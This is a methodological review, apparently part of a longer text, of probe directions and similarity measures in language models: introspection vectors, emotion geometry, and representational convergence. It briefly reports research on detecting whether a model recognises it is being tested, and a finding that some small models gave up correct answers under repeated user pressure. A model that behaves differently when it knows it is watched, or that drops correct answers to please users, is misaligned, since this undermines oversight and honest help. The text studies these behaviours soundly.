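Every text in a group came from one prompt, so the high cosines within each group show only that repeating a prompt gives similar vectors, which would be true of almost any prompt. A more useful figure would be the cosine between "glint" in the lake scene and "glint" in, say, a detective story about a knife. If that were also about 0.53, the comparison would give no reason to think that self-reference matters.

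Dadfar then tested whether the difference extends to other texts. He subtracted the average lake vector from the average self-examination vector, and measured how far 40 new prompts lay along the resulting direction. Twenty of the prompts asked for introspection and twenty didn't. The separation, measured by Cohen's $d$, was

$$d=\frac{\text{difference between the group averages}}{\text{typical spread within a group}}=4.27,$$

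with a 95% confidence interval from 3.08 to 6.51. If both groups were bell-shaped and equally spread out, a cutoff halfway between them would misplace fewer than 2% of the prompts.

A pilot with five prompts per group had given 8.87, and Dadfar attributes the drop to small-sample inflation. The standard correction for the upward bias of $d$ in small samples lowers 8.87 only to about 8.0. The rest of the drop could be chance, since five prompts give a poor estimate of the spread. It could also be that Dadfar made the larger set more varied, since more variety within a group raises the denominator of $d$. For example, comparing twenty near-copies of one introspective prompt with twenty near-copies of a prompt about freezing water would produce a very large $d$, but we would learn no more about the model.

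Only one of the 40 prompts fell where the groups overlap. It was a non-introspective prompt about CPU architecture, and Dadfar attributes its high score to its frequent use of the word "processing". The prompt uses the vocabulary of self-examination without asking the model about itself, so its score suggests that the direction may track vocabulary rather than introspection. One prompt isn't enough to establish this, but the examples Dadfar quotes raise the same concern. An introspective test prompt contains "examine" and "processing", as does the prompt that produced the direction. A non-introspective one asks the model to describe what happens when water freezes, and the lake prompt also contained "describe" and "water". Dadfar says the test prompts contain none of the extraction vocabulary, which may be true of "glint" but isn't true of these words.

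Another, better-matched comparison in the study used prompts that asked for self-examination but told the model that it was statistical pattern-matching with no inner life. Prompts without that denial scored about 2.4 times as high along the direction. Dadfar takes this as a sign that the direction measures degrees of introspection. But both kinds of prompt are about the model, so they should score about equally along a direction for self-reference alone. A direction for experiential rather than mechanical wording would explain the result at least as well.

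Dadfar also reports that the direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusals, with a cosine of −0.026 in the 8B model. This is unsurprising because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. The result rules out refusal as an explanation, but not wording, subject or format.

The study's main claim is that a model's self-descriptions track its activations. Over 50 self-examination runs of Llama 3.1-70B, the more words like "loop" a run contained, the more strongly its activation lengths were correlated from one token to the next ($r=0.44$). In 25 runs on subjects such as roller coasters and knitting, the correlation with "loop" words was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the link is specific to self-examination. However, a standard test of the difference between those two correlations gives a $p$-value of about 0.10, and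 the control word "pull", an ordinary word from the prompt, had a correlation of 0.40. The evidence from Qwen 2.5-32B is stronger. "Mirror" words correlated at 0.62 with slow changes in activation length during self-examination and at −0.09 in descriptions of lakes and glass. But the descriptive runs used a different task and format, so even this contrast doesn't isolate self-reference.

### What a matched control set looks like

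A matched set would change whether a prompt is about the model while keeping the task and wording as constant as possible. Four prompts are enough to show the idea:

| | About the model | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | "Examine your own processing step by step." | "Examine a CPU's processing step by step." |
| Scene | "Describe a scene in which you sort letters." | "Describe a scene in which a clerk sorts letters." |

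Suppose self-reference adds a vector $s$ to the activation and the examination task adds a vector $t$. Dadfar's contrast resembles subtracting the bottom right prompt's activation from the top left prompt's, which gives $s+t$. More generations from those two prompts would make the estimate of $s+t$ more precise but would not separate $s$ from $t$. Subtracting the right prompt's activation from the left prompt's in each row gives $s$ alone.

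The two rows also check each other. If the model has a general representation of self-reference, the differences from the two rows should point in roughly the same direction. In practice, the set would need many more rows, including some like "Examine your company's processing of orders", where "your" appears but the model isn't the subject. (Self-other overlap training, which pushes a model's activations for prompts about itself and about others together, depends on the same kind of matching.)

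Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built a crossed set of this kind for a different concept, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually find a direction for this concept by averaging activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical task text inside each.

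Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, although all were meant to capture the same concept. About 27% of the variation in direction was common to every framing, and nearly all of the rest was specific to particular wordings. Dadfar's direction comes from one pair of prompts, so its consistency over ten generations is weak evidence of what another pair would have produced.

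The choice of framing also changed the conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its apparent awareness of being tested was 0.94 with one framing of ordinary use and −0.82 with another. Noël estimates that comparing these models with one pair of framings has a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54.

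Noël found a second weakness in the 400 items that researchers use to score these directions. The "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" items are real user requests, so the two groups differ whether or not a model recognises a test. A direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Dadfar's 40 prompts need the same check, using a direction built from texts that contain words such as "examine" and "processing" but have nothing to do with the model.

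### How Anthropic built emotion vectors

Research on emotion concepts uses larger and better-matched sets of texts. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted a vector for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) describes their method in detail and repeats it on another model.

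Sofroniew and colleagues started with 100 everyday topics. For each combination of topic and emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories that conveyed the emotion without naming it, which gave 205,200 stories in all. The researchers then recorded Claude's activations as it read the stories, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They averaged over each story's tokens from the 50th onward, when the emotion should be clear. If $\mu_e$ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of all 171 such averages, the vector for that emotion is

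$$v_e=\mu_e-\bar\mu.$$

Finally, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variance in them, and removed those directions from every $v_e$. They did this to filter out features of the text unrelated to emotion.

Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so a difference in topic can't explain why the vectors for "afraid" and "proud" differ. Vocabulary is harder to match, because stories about grief use different words from stories about joy, even when both are set in the same kitchen. Subtracting the mean $\bar\mu$ also makes each vector relative to the other emotions on the list.

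The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for about 27% of the variance and ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, which psychologists call valence. The second accounted for about 14% and ran from calm to excited, which they call arousal. Psychologists have long arranged emotions in a circle on these two dimensions. For the 45 emotions that people had rated, the first direction correlated with valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66. The vectors also formed recognisable groups, such as anger with hostility and fear with panic.

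### The same arrangement in Gemma

Hollowell applied the method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The original stories weren't available, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set from the published prompt. He also ran the analysis on Gemma's input embeddings, which are the tokens' vectors before any layer has run.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, two-thirds depth | Gemma, input embeddings only |
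|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the main direction | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance on the next direction | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Claude and Gemma agree closely, and with only 45 rated emotions the gap between 0.81 and 0.72 could be chance. The input embeddings matter more for interpreting the result. Before any confounds are removed, the embedding version of an emotion vector is

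$$v_e^{\text{emb}}=\sum_w\big(f_{e,w}-\bar f_w\big)\,E_w,$$

where $E_w$ is the starting vector of token $w$, $f_{e,w}$ is its share of the tokens in the stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar f_w$ is its average share over all emotions. This depends only on how often each token appears. Shuffling the words of every story would leave it unchanged, apart from which words fall before the 50th token.

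"Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 in the embeddings, compared with 0.987 at two-thirds depth. The table of similarities between the 171 emotions in the embeddings had a similarity of 0.88 to the table at two-thirds depth. Much of the arrangement therefore follows from which words Claude chose for each emotion. The embeddings are themselves learned, so they may already place "trembling" near "shaking", but producing this geometry doesn't require understanding a story. Arousal is the clear exception, with a correlation that rises from 0.18 to 0.67. The layers must be computing something about how agitated a story is that word counts don't capture.

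Hollowell nevertheless doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it depends on the list of emotions. When he drew random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second direction in two out of three subsets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Another group had used 27 emotions and reported that no single direction captured arousal. Hollowell's result suggests the two studies disagree because they used different lists, not different models. Valence was stable across smaller lists and a wide range of layers. The finer families were less stable, with about a third of the emotions changing groups when he reran the clustering with a different random seed.

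### A check on natural text

Claude wrote all the stories, so the arrangement could be peculiar to Claude's fiction. Hollowell checked this on 831,703 tokens of other text. For each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions, he measured the correlation between the two vectors' activations across tokens. Over all pairs, these correlations closely matched the cosines between the vectors ($r=0.907$).

This looks like strong confirmation, but algebra produces some of the agreement. Let $h$ be a token's activation vector and let $\Sigma$ describe how activations vary and covary over the text. The correlation between two emotions' activations is

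$$\operatorname{corr}(h\cdot v_e,\;h\cdot v_f)=\frac{v_e^\top\Sigma\,v_f}{\sqrt{v_e^\top\Sigma\,v_e}\,\sqrt{v_f^\top\Sigma\,v_f}}.$$

If activations vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma$ cancels and the right-hand side equals $\cos(v_e,v_f)$. Random noise with this property would therefore give perfect agreement for all 14,535 pairs, even though it carries no information about text or emotion. Nearly any input produces similar responses along two vectors that point in almost the same direction.

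Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a score of 0.907 wasn't guaranteed, and it shows that natural text doesn't badly distort the arrangement of the vectors. To test whether the result is specific to emotion, one could rotate all 171 vectors together at random, which keeps every cosine between them, and repeat the test. If the rotated vectors also scored about 0.9, the original score wouldn't be evidence of anything specific to emotion. Hollowell's own checks, which removed differences between documents and left out extreme activations, lowered the score only to about 0.89, but they don't test whether the result is specific to emotion. The text also came only from the 723 documents, out of 47,274, that contained the vectors' strongest activations.

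From reading the passages, Hollowell judges that the vectors generally pick out emotional stretches of text, but the strongest activation often lands on an odd token. In about half of the top passages, it fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. The peak fell on the emotion's own name in only nine of the 148 top documents that contained it. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit, which was part of a placeholder that had replaced someone's name.

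### Twenty-one emotions in small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares how twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters represent 21 emotions. All the models read the same short passages, which described each emotion in the third person. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the final token's vector over the passages and subtracted the overall average. Jeong then computed the cosine between each pair of emotions and compared the resulting tables across models. Between assistant models from five families, the tables correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Between base and assistant versions of the same model, they correlated above 0.91, which suggests that assistant training barely changes how similar the emotions are to one another.

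The agreement depends heavily on using the same procedure. Jeong compared vectors from passages that a model read with vectors from text that the model wrote when asked to express an emotion. The two methods gave arrangements that correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing details of the writing method, such as the number of prompts or the point at which Jeong read the activations, could lower the correlation to 0.02 or 0.03. Storing the model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16, with everything else the same, gave correlations of 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

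Two different models reading the same passages therefore agree far more than two methods applied to the same model, so it is hard to treat the arrangement as a fixed property of a model. A baseline like Hollowell's, which uses only the words in the passages, would help show how much of the agreement between models comes from the shared text.

Jeong also warns about anisotropy. In the base version of Gemma-3 1B, unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, and the model's emotion table correlated at only about 0.2 with those of all the other models, including its own assistant version. Jeong recommends treating such a model as unreliable to measure, not as genuinely different. The shared offset alone can't explain the low correlations, because centring had already removed it from the emotion vectors. Jeong can't rule out rounding error as a cause, because 16-bit arithmetic broke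 down completely in the model's later layers.

For each model, Jeong used the layer where the 21 centred vectors had the lowest average cosine, reasoning that the emotions are best separated there. But if the centred vectors have equal length, their average cosine is always −0.05, the lowest value possible for 21 vectors. The criterion therefore favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths, even if many of the emotions are close together.

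### What emotion geometry says about the model

These results might mean that a model distinguishes emotion concepts, that it has learned how people write about emotions, or that it is itself in an emotional state when a vector is active. The geometry doesn't support these claims equally.

There is good evidence that models distinguish the concepts. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found such evidence using texts written by people, so their result doesn't rely on Claude's fiction. They computed eight emotion vectors in two small Qwen models from 7,417 labelled online comments. A simple classifier given only a tweet's position along those vectors distinguished positive tweets from negative ones 89% of the time in one model and 91% in the other.

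This shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it. When Khan and colleagues removed the emotion directions, the models' own accuracy on tweets fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than after removing random directions that caused a matched amount of change. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion directions seem to matter somewhat for judging sentiment, but Khan and colleagues note that these results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

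The geometry best fits the claim that models have learned how people write about emotions. Learning that stories about scared and frightened people use similar words and develop in similar ways helps a model predict text. The arrangement appears in base models, and much of it appears in the input embeddings. Hollowell also cites earlier work that found valence, but not arousal, among the leading dimensions of simple word vectors. The human ratings also concern language, since they come from 300 people who rated emotion terms in the 1970s. A high correlation therefore shows that the model arranges emotions as people rate the words for them. The vectors for the 171 emotions come from stories written by Claude, which learned from human writing, but Hollowell leaves open whether stories by people would give the same arrangement.

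The geometry is almost no evidence that the model is in an emotional state. To predict the next line of a story about a frightened sailor, a model has to keep track of the sailor's fear whether or not the model itself can be afraid, so the geometry should be the same in both cases. Tables of word vectors, which nobody thinks have emotions, also have a valence dimension.

Jeong found that under repeated pressure from a user, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up correct answers in 80% of test scenarios, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 20%. Their emotion tables still correlated at 0.81, about the average for the models in the study. This is only one pair of models, but it is another reason for caution, because it shows that models with similar emotion geometry can react very differently to the same social pressure.

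Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", based on experiments in which they changed the activations and observed changes in behaviour. The arrangement of the vectors alone can't establish this. Someone who thinks an emotion is whatever state plays the right causal role would also need that kind of experimental evidence, because averages over stories contain no information about what a state causes.

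Hollowell notes that a single direction may not specify whose emotion it represents. Better-matched prompts could at least test this. "The assistant is afraid and the nurse is calm" contains the same words as "The nurse is afraid and the assistant is calm". If the "afraid" vector responds equally to both, it probably tracks the mention of fear. If it responds more when the assistant is afraid, it carries some information about who is afraid, but the model could still be representing the assistant as it would a character in a story.

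## Comparing models on ordinary text

The most ambitious claim based on similarity scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained only on text and a model trained only on pictures should arrange the same things in similar ways, and the similarity should increase as the models become more capable.

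To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, treating each picture and its caption as one stimulus. They scored each pair of models by mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) with $k=10$. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. The trend was only weak when similarity was measured with CKA.

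A score of this kind measures agreement between two models, not how well either one represents reality. Huh and colleagues describe the shared reality as a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes the related objection that such a distribution isn't itself a representation, so it's unclear how representations could converge to it. The scores can at least provide some evidence on the narrower question of whether models are becoming more alike.

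### Scores that rise without any agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the reported convergence comes from how similarity is measured. More capable models tend to be wider (more numbers per vector) and deeper (more layers), and both can raise a similarity score even if the two models have nothing in common.

Take width first. Suppose two systems give $n$ stimuli completely unrelated random vectors, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $C$ be the table of covariances between every coordinate of one system and every coordinate of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but in a finite sample each one misses zero by a little, and its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. The table has $d_xd_y$ entries, so

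$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the numerator of linear CKA. Gröger and colleagues find that, after division by CKA's denominator, the null baseline grows in proportion to $d/n$. In this idealised case, the baseline for two systems of equal width $d$ is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 stimuli, unrelated vectors of 768 numbers would score about 0.43, and unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers about 0.80.

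CKA compares two tables of dot products, each of which includes every stimulus's dot product with itself. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. The tables therefore look alike whatever the stimuli are. Gröger and colleagues prove that even when two such systems share a genuine signal, with a true CKA of, say, 0.25, the measured CKA still approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows and the number of stimuli stays fixed.

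Real activation vectors don't vary equally in all directions, and this lowers the baseline. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction, the quantity that matters is roughly an effective number of dimensions,

$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which can be far smaller than $d$ when a few directions hold most of the variance. An analyst therefore can't correct a score by subtracting $d/n$ and has to estimate the baseline from the activations themselves. Width does still matter in real networks. On the same 1,024 images, Gröger and colleagues compared vision models from the same family but of different widths, and the size of the necessary correction correlated at 0.88 with the two models' combined width.

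mKNN has a much lower baseline, $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.0098 for $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$ at any width. RSA also avoids the problem because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance before correlating. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's null baseline stayed near zero at every width.

Depth raises scores through selection. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every layer with every layer and report the best match. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers give $M=L_AL_B$ comparisons. If unrelated layers score $\mu$ on average, with chance fluctuations of typical size $\sigma$, the expected maximum satisfies

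$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than $M$, but a deeper model still has more chances of a lucky match.

How much these two artefacts matter depends on $\sigma$. For mKNN with 1,024 stimuli and $k=10$, chance fluctuations are about 0.001 if we treat the stimuli as independent. Even the best of 1,024 layer pairs would then exceed the baseline by less than 0.004, so neither artefact can change an mKNN score of, for example, 0.135 by much.

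### Shuffling the stimuli

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by breaking the link between the two systems and computing the score again. Their procedure for two models with many layers is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the stimuli in one model, so that each picture has a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
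3. Recompute every layer pair and again keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 200 to 500 times. Call the number of repeats $K$.
5. Put the real score and the $K$ shuffled scores in order. For a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $0.95(K+1)$, rounded up. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 scores.
6. Compute the $p$-value and the calibrated score:

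$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1},\qquad T_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50. A perfect score stays at 1. Step 3 has to repeat the search over layers so that taking the highest score raises the shuffled scores as much as the real one. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, unrelated deep models still scored too high.

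The set of four sentences about cats and interest rates is small enough to try every shuffle. Models P and Q had an RSA score of 0.886. Of the 24 ways to assign the sentences to Q's four vectors, three score at least that high, including the correct one, so $p=3/24=0.125$. One wrong assignment, which swaps the sentences about the kitten on the sofa and the cat on the roof, scores the maximum of 1.

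If we shuffle only the three cat sentences and leave the interest-rate sentence in place, three of the six possible assignments score at least 0.886, so $p$ rises to 0.5. Even the lowest score is 0.54. This test therefore gives no evidence that P and Q are similar in any way except that both separate the interest-rate sentence from the cat sentences.

The choice of shuffle therefore determines which kind of agreement counts as chance. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the stimuli are interchangeable if the systems are unrelated, and that grouped stimuli need restricted shuffles. If a set has a hundred sentences from each of ten documents, two models that agree only about which document a sentence comes from can get a tiny $p$-value under an unrestricted shuffle. Shuffling within documents tests for agreement beyond document membership.

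Calibration doesn't remove stimulus confounds either. In the earlier example of short notes about the sea and long reports about tax, one system responded only to subject and the other only to length. With a hundred such texts, almost every shuffle would mix up notes and reports and lower the score. The match would easily pass the test because it isn't due to chance, even though the two systems respond to different things.

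### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Platonic comparison on 1,024 Wikipedia image–caption pairs, with 12 language models and 17 vision models. This gave 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
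|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models are converging on which stimuli are neighbours, but not in their global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but models can have the same neighbours without having the same geometry.

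The table shows a clear contrast between the two kinds of measure. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. But there are only 12 language models, and a correlation of that size across 12 independent cases could easily be chance. The correlations also measure how regularly a score rises with capability, so a small but steady rise could produce 0.84.

The row for unbiased CKA is harder to explain. This version excludes the diagonal, so width should hardly inflate it, yet calibration removes its trend completely. The cause may be selection among layers or chance fluctuations that are larger in some models than in others.

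All 204 pairs still scored above chance at the 5% level on both the global and local measures, but the rise in global similarity with capability mostly disappeared.

Gröger and colleagues add that models agree on which stimuli are neighbours but not on how far away the neighbours are. The evidence for this second part is weak. It comes from a version of CKA that replaces each dot product with

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

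where a small $\sigma$ is meant to make only close neighbours count. At $\sigma=0.1$, raw scores were close to 1 and calibrated scores close to 0. But if the vectors have length 1, a typical nearest neighbour in this picture set is about 0.63 away, and the formula gives it a similarity of about 0.000000002. Each stimulus is then similar only to itself, so the two tables match under every shuffle and the calibrated score has to be zero. At $\sigma=0.5$, where near neighbours do count, Gröger and colleagues found significant agreement. The test at 0.1 therefore can't show that models disagree about local distances.

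### How local ten neighbours are

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the figure of 0.63 in *Back into Plato's Cave*, where they question whether these neighbourhoods are local at all. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the set. In such a sparse set, the nearest caption to one about a particular car may be the only other caption about a car, so both models will find it. In a denser set, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make.

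Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 stimuli and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours. Between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN with $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the pool grew to 15 million. When they instead set $k$ to 1% of the pool, agreement stayed about the same. On this view, the global agreement that weakens under calibration and the "local" agreement that survives are both coarse agreement about categories.

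Some of that fall comes from how mKNN is calculated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that enlarging the pool with $k$ fixed brings each stimulus's nearest neighbours closer to it, so mKNN tests a finer distinction. Relative to chance, agreement increased, from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap of about 1% can't count as convergence. Their better evidence is that pairs of models of the same kind (two vision models or two language models) kept their agreement as the pool grew, so a larger pool doesn't automatically lower agreement.

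The rise in agreement between vision and language models with capability also depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levels off for recent language models in the original set-up. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026) found that it keeps rising for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. A terse caption, such as a place name, leaves out most of what the picture contains, so a better language model can extract little more from it. Even with better captions, agreement remained well below that between models of the same kind.

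### Nearby and distant texts

Wu and Khosla compared language models with one another, using 16 models from BERT to Mistral-7B. Besides the deliberately altered sentences in their other experiments, they used two sets of 10,000 sentences from the web. To compare local and global agreement on one scale, they introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA. Rank all the distances in each model, and let $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ be the ranks of the distance between texts $i$ and $j$ in the two models. Then give each pair of texts a weight $W_{ij}$ and compute

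$$\text{NW-RSA}=\frac{\sum W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}},$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the weighted averages. In the simplest version, a pair has weight 1 if either text is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. If every pair has weight 1, the result is ordinary RSA.

The score was about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 50 texts (the closest 0.5% of the set), about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs. Wu and Khosla conclude that language models agree on the broad arrangement of sentences but much less on their fine arrangement.

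In their simulations of clustered points, the same near-neighbour score was far above the global score in one version and far below it in the other, so the measure doesn't guarantee this result.

This finding and the Aristotelian hypothesis, which says that local agreement is what models share, can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Gröger and colleagues study which kind of agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla study which kind is higher within a given pair of models. If local agreement rose from 0.05 in small models to 0.15 in large ones while global agreement stayed at 0.50, only local agreement would be growing, but global agreement would still be higher throughout. Wu and Khosla make this point themselves.

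The papers also measure different aspects of a neighbourhood. mKNN counts the neighbours two models share and ignores their order. Two models that give every text the same ten neighbours get a perfect mKNN score, even if they rank those ten quite differently. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA is sensitive to that ranking. One paper compares language models with vision models, while the other compares language models with each other.

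### Whether 0.10 is low

A local score of 0.10 next to a global score of 0.53 looks like a large gap, but some of it may come from the narrow range of distances among neighbours. Height predicts success at basketball fairly well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The same thing happens when an analyst keeps only the closest texts. If the relation between the two models' ranks is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, a standard formula gives the correlation $r$ among the selected pairs:

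$$r=\frac{Rs}{\sqrt{1-R^2+R^2s^2}}.$$

Here $R$ is the correlation over all pairs, and $s$ is the spread of one model's ranks among the selected pairs, as a fraction of their spread over all pairs. With $R=0.53$, the correlation drops to 0.10 when $s$ is about 0.16. Selecting only the closest 1% of pairs in one model would make $s$ about 0.01. So a narrow range could in principle account for the entire gap, even if the models agree about close pairs as well as they do about distant ones. The formula is only a rough guide, because ranks near the bottom of the scale have less room to scatter, which weakens the effect of a narrow range.

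The rule for selecting pairs causes a second problem, because it keeps a pair that is close in *either* model. Suppose the two models are completely unrelated, and scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. About half of the selected pairs are close in the first model, so $u$ is near 0 and $v$ could be anywhere in the range. For the other half, $v$ is near 0 and $u$ could be anywhere. Then $u$ and $v$ each have mean ¼ and variance $\tfrac5{48}$, and their covariance is $-\tfrac1{16}$, which gives a correlation of −0.6. The null baseline for very small neighbourhoods can therefore be far below zero, whereas for all pairs it is zero. This helps to explain the near-neighbour score of −0.16 in the simulation that scrambled the points inside each cluster. Relative to its own baseline, a score of 0.10 might represent a good deal of agreement.

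Wu and Khosla also used a second weighting, which declines smoothly with distance in both models. Each weight is the product of one factor from each model, so unrelated models stay unrelated after weighting and the baseline is zero. Local scores were again well below global ones, so the selection rule can't fully explain the low local scores, though the narrow range still could.

A direct check would be to add random noise to one model's vectors until the noisy copy has a global score of 0.53 with the original, and then compute the local score. If the local score also came to about 0.10, uniform noise would be enough to produce the gap, and the gap would not be evidence of anything particular about how language models represent similar sentences. Without this check, the result is better evidence that models share a broad arrangement than that they differ in the details.

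### Chance on these texts and agreement on others

The permutation test keeps the same texts but shuffles how they are paired, which checks whether two models match better than chance on the stimuli in the set. All 204 vision–language pairs passed, most with the smallest $p$-value that 500 shuffles allow, about 0.002. This is strong evidence that the match on those 1,024 captions isn't an accident of pairing, but the test provides no evidence about what the score would be on another 1,024 captions.

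An analyst has to keep the pairing and change the texts to answer that question, as Schütt and colleagues do when they resample stimuli. They also simulated what happens when researchers skip this step. Two models predicted brain data equally well over 1,000 stimuli, and each simulated experiment used a smaller sample of those stimuli. Tests that allowed for variation between people but not between stimuli should have had a false positive rate of 5%. With 40 simulated people, the rate was 60%.

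Adding people made the error worse. On any sample of stimuli, one of the two models will be slightly ahead by luck. Collecting data from more people makes the estimate of that lead more precise, until it looks like a reliable difference, but the lead would disappear or reverse on a new sample of stimuli.

Studies of language models can make the same mistake, with models in place of people. Wu and Khosla's error bars show variation across pairs of models, and 16 models form up to 120 pairs. Narrow error bars of this kind mean that the average over pairs is precise for the sentences tested, but they don't show how much it would change with different sentences. The pairs also aren't independent, since each model belongs to up to 15 of them.

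Anyone who wants to generalise to new models and new texts together can resample both, but doing this naively overstates the uncertainty. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance that comes from the choice of models, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance from the choice of texts, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance from noise and from models reacting differently to particular texts. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both at once counts the last part three times:

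$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}\approx\sigma_m^2+\sigma_t^2+3\sigma_e^2.$$

Resampling only the models gives about $\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2$, and resampling only the texts gives about $\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2$. Doubling the sum of these two estimates and subtracting $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$ leaves the correct total, $\sigma_m^2+\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2$.

Resampling with replacement raises the mKNN score because it puts several copies of some texts in the set, and a copy is always the nearest neighbour of its original in both models. Drawing smaller subsets without repeats avoids this, but the baseline $k/(n-1)$ must then be computed with $n$ set to the subset size.

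Wu and Khosla ran their analysis on more than one collection of texts. Their two web collections gave similar curves, which suggests that the result would hold for other sentences from the web. A third collection, of 2,000 sentences that were nearly all six words long, gave lower agreement between the same kinds of model. Other researchers had chosen or edited some of these sentences to produce unusually strong or weak responses in the human brain. But agreement was also lower on the collection's 1,000 ordinary sentences, which those researchers had picked to cover varied topics and genres, and resampling the web sentences would not have predicted this.

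## Comparing models on deliberately altered text

On ordinary web sentences, pairs of language models had an average RSA score of about 0.53, but that score doesn't show what the models agree about. Two reports of football matches share a topic, words, grammar and often length. A model that responded only to shared words would place them close together, and so would a model that understood them. More web text would not remove this mimic effect, because these properties vary together there too. Researchers therefore alter texts so that one property changes while the others stay as constant as possible.

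### Ways of altering a text

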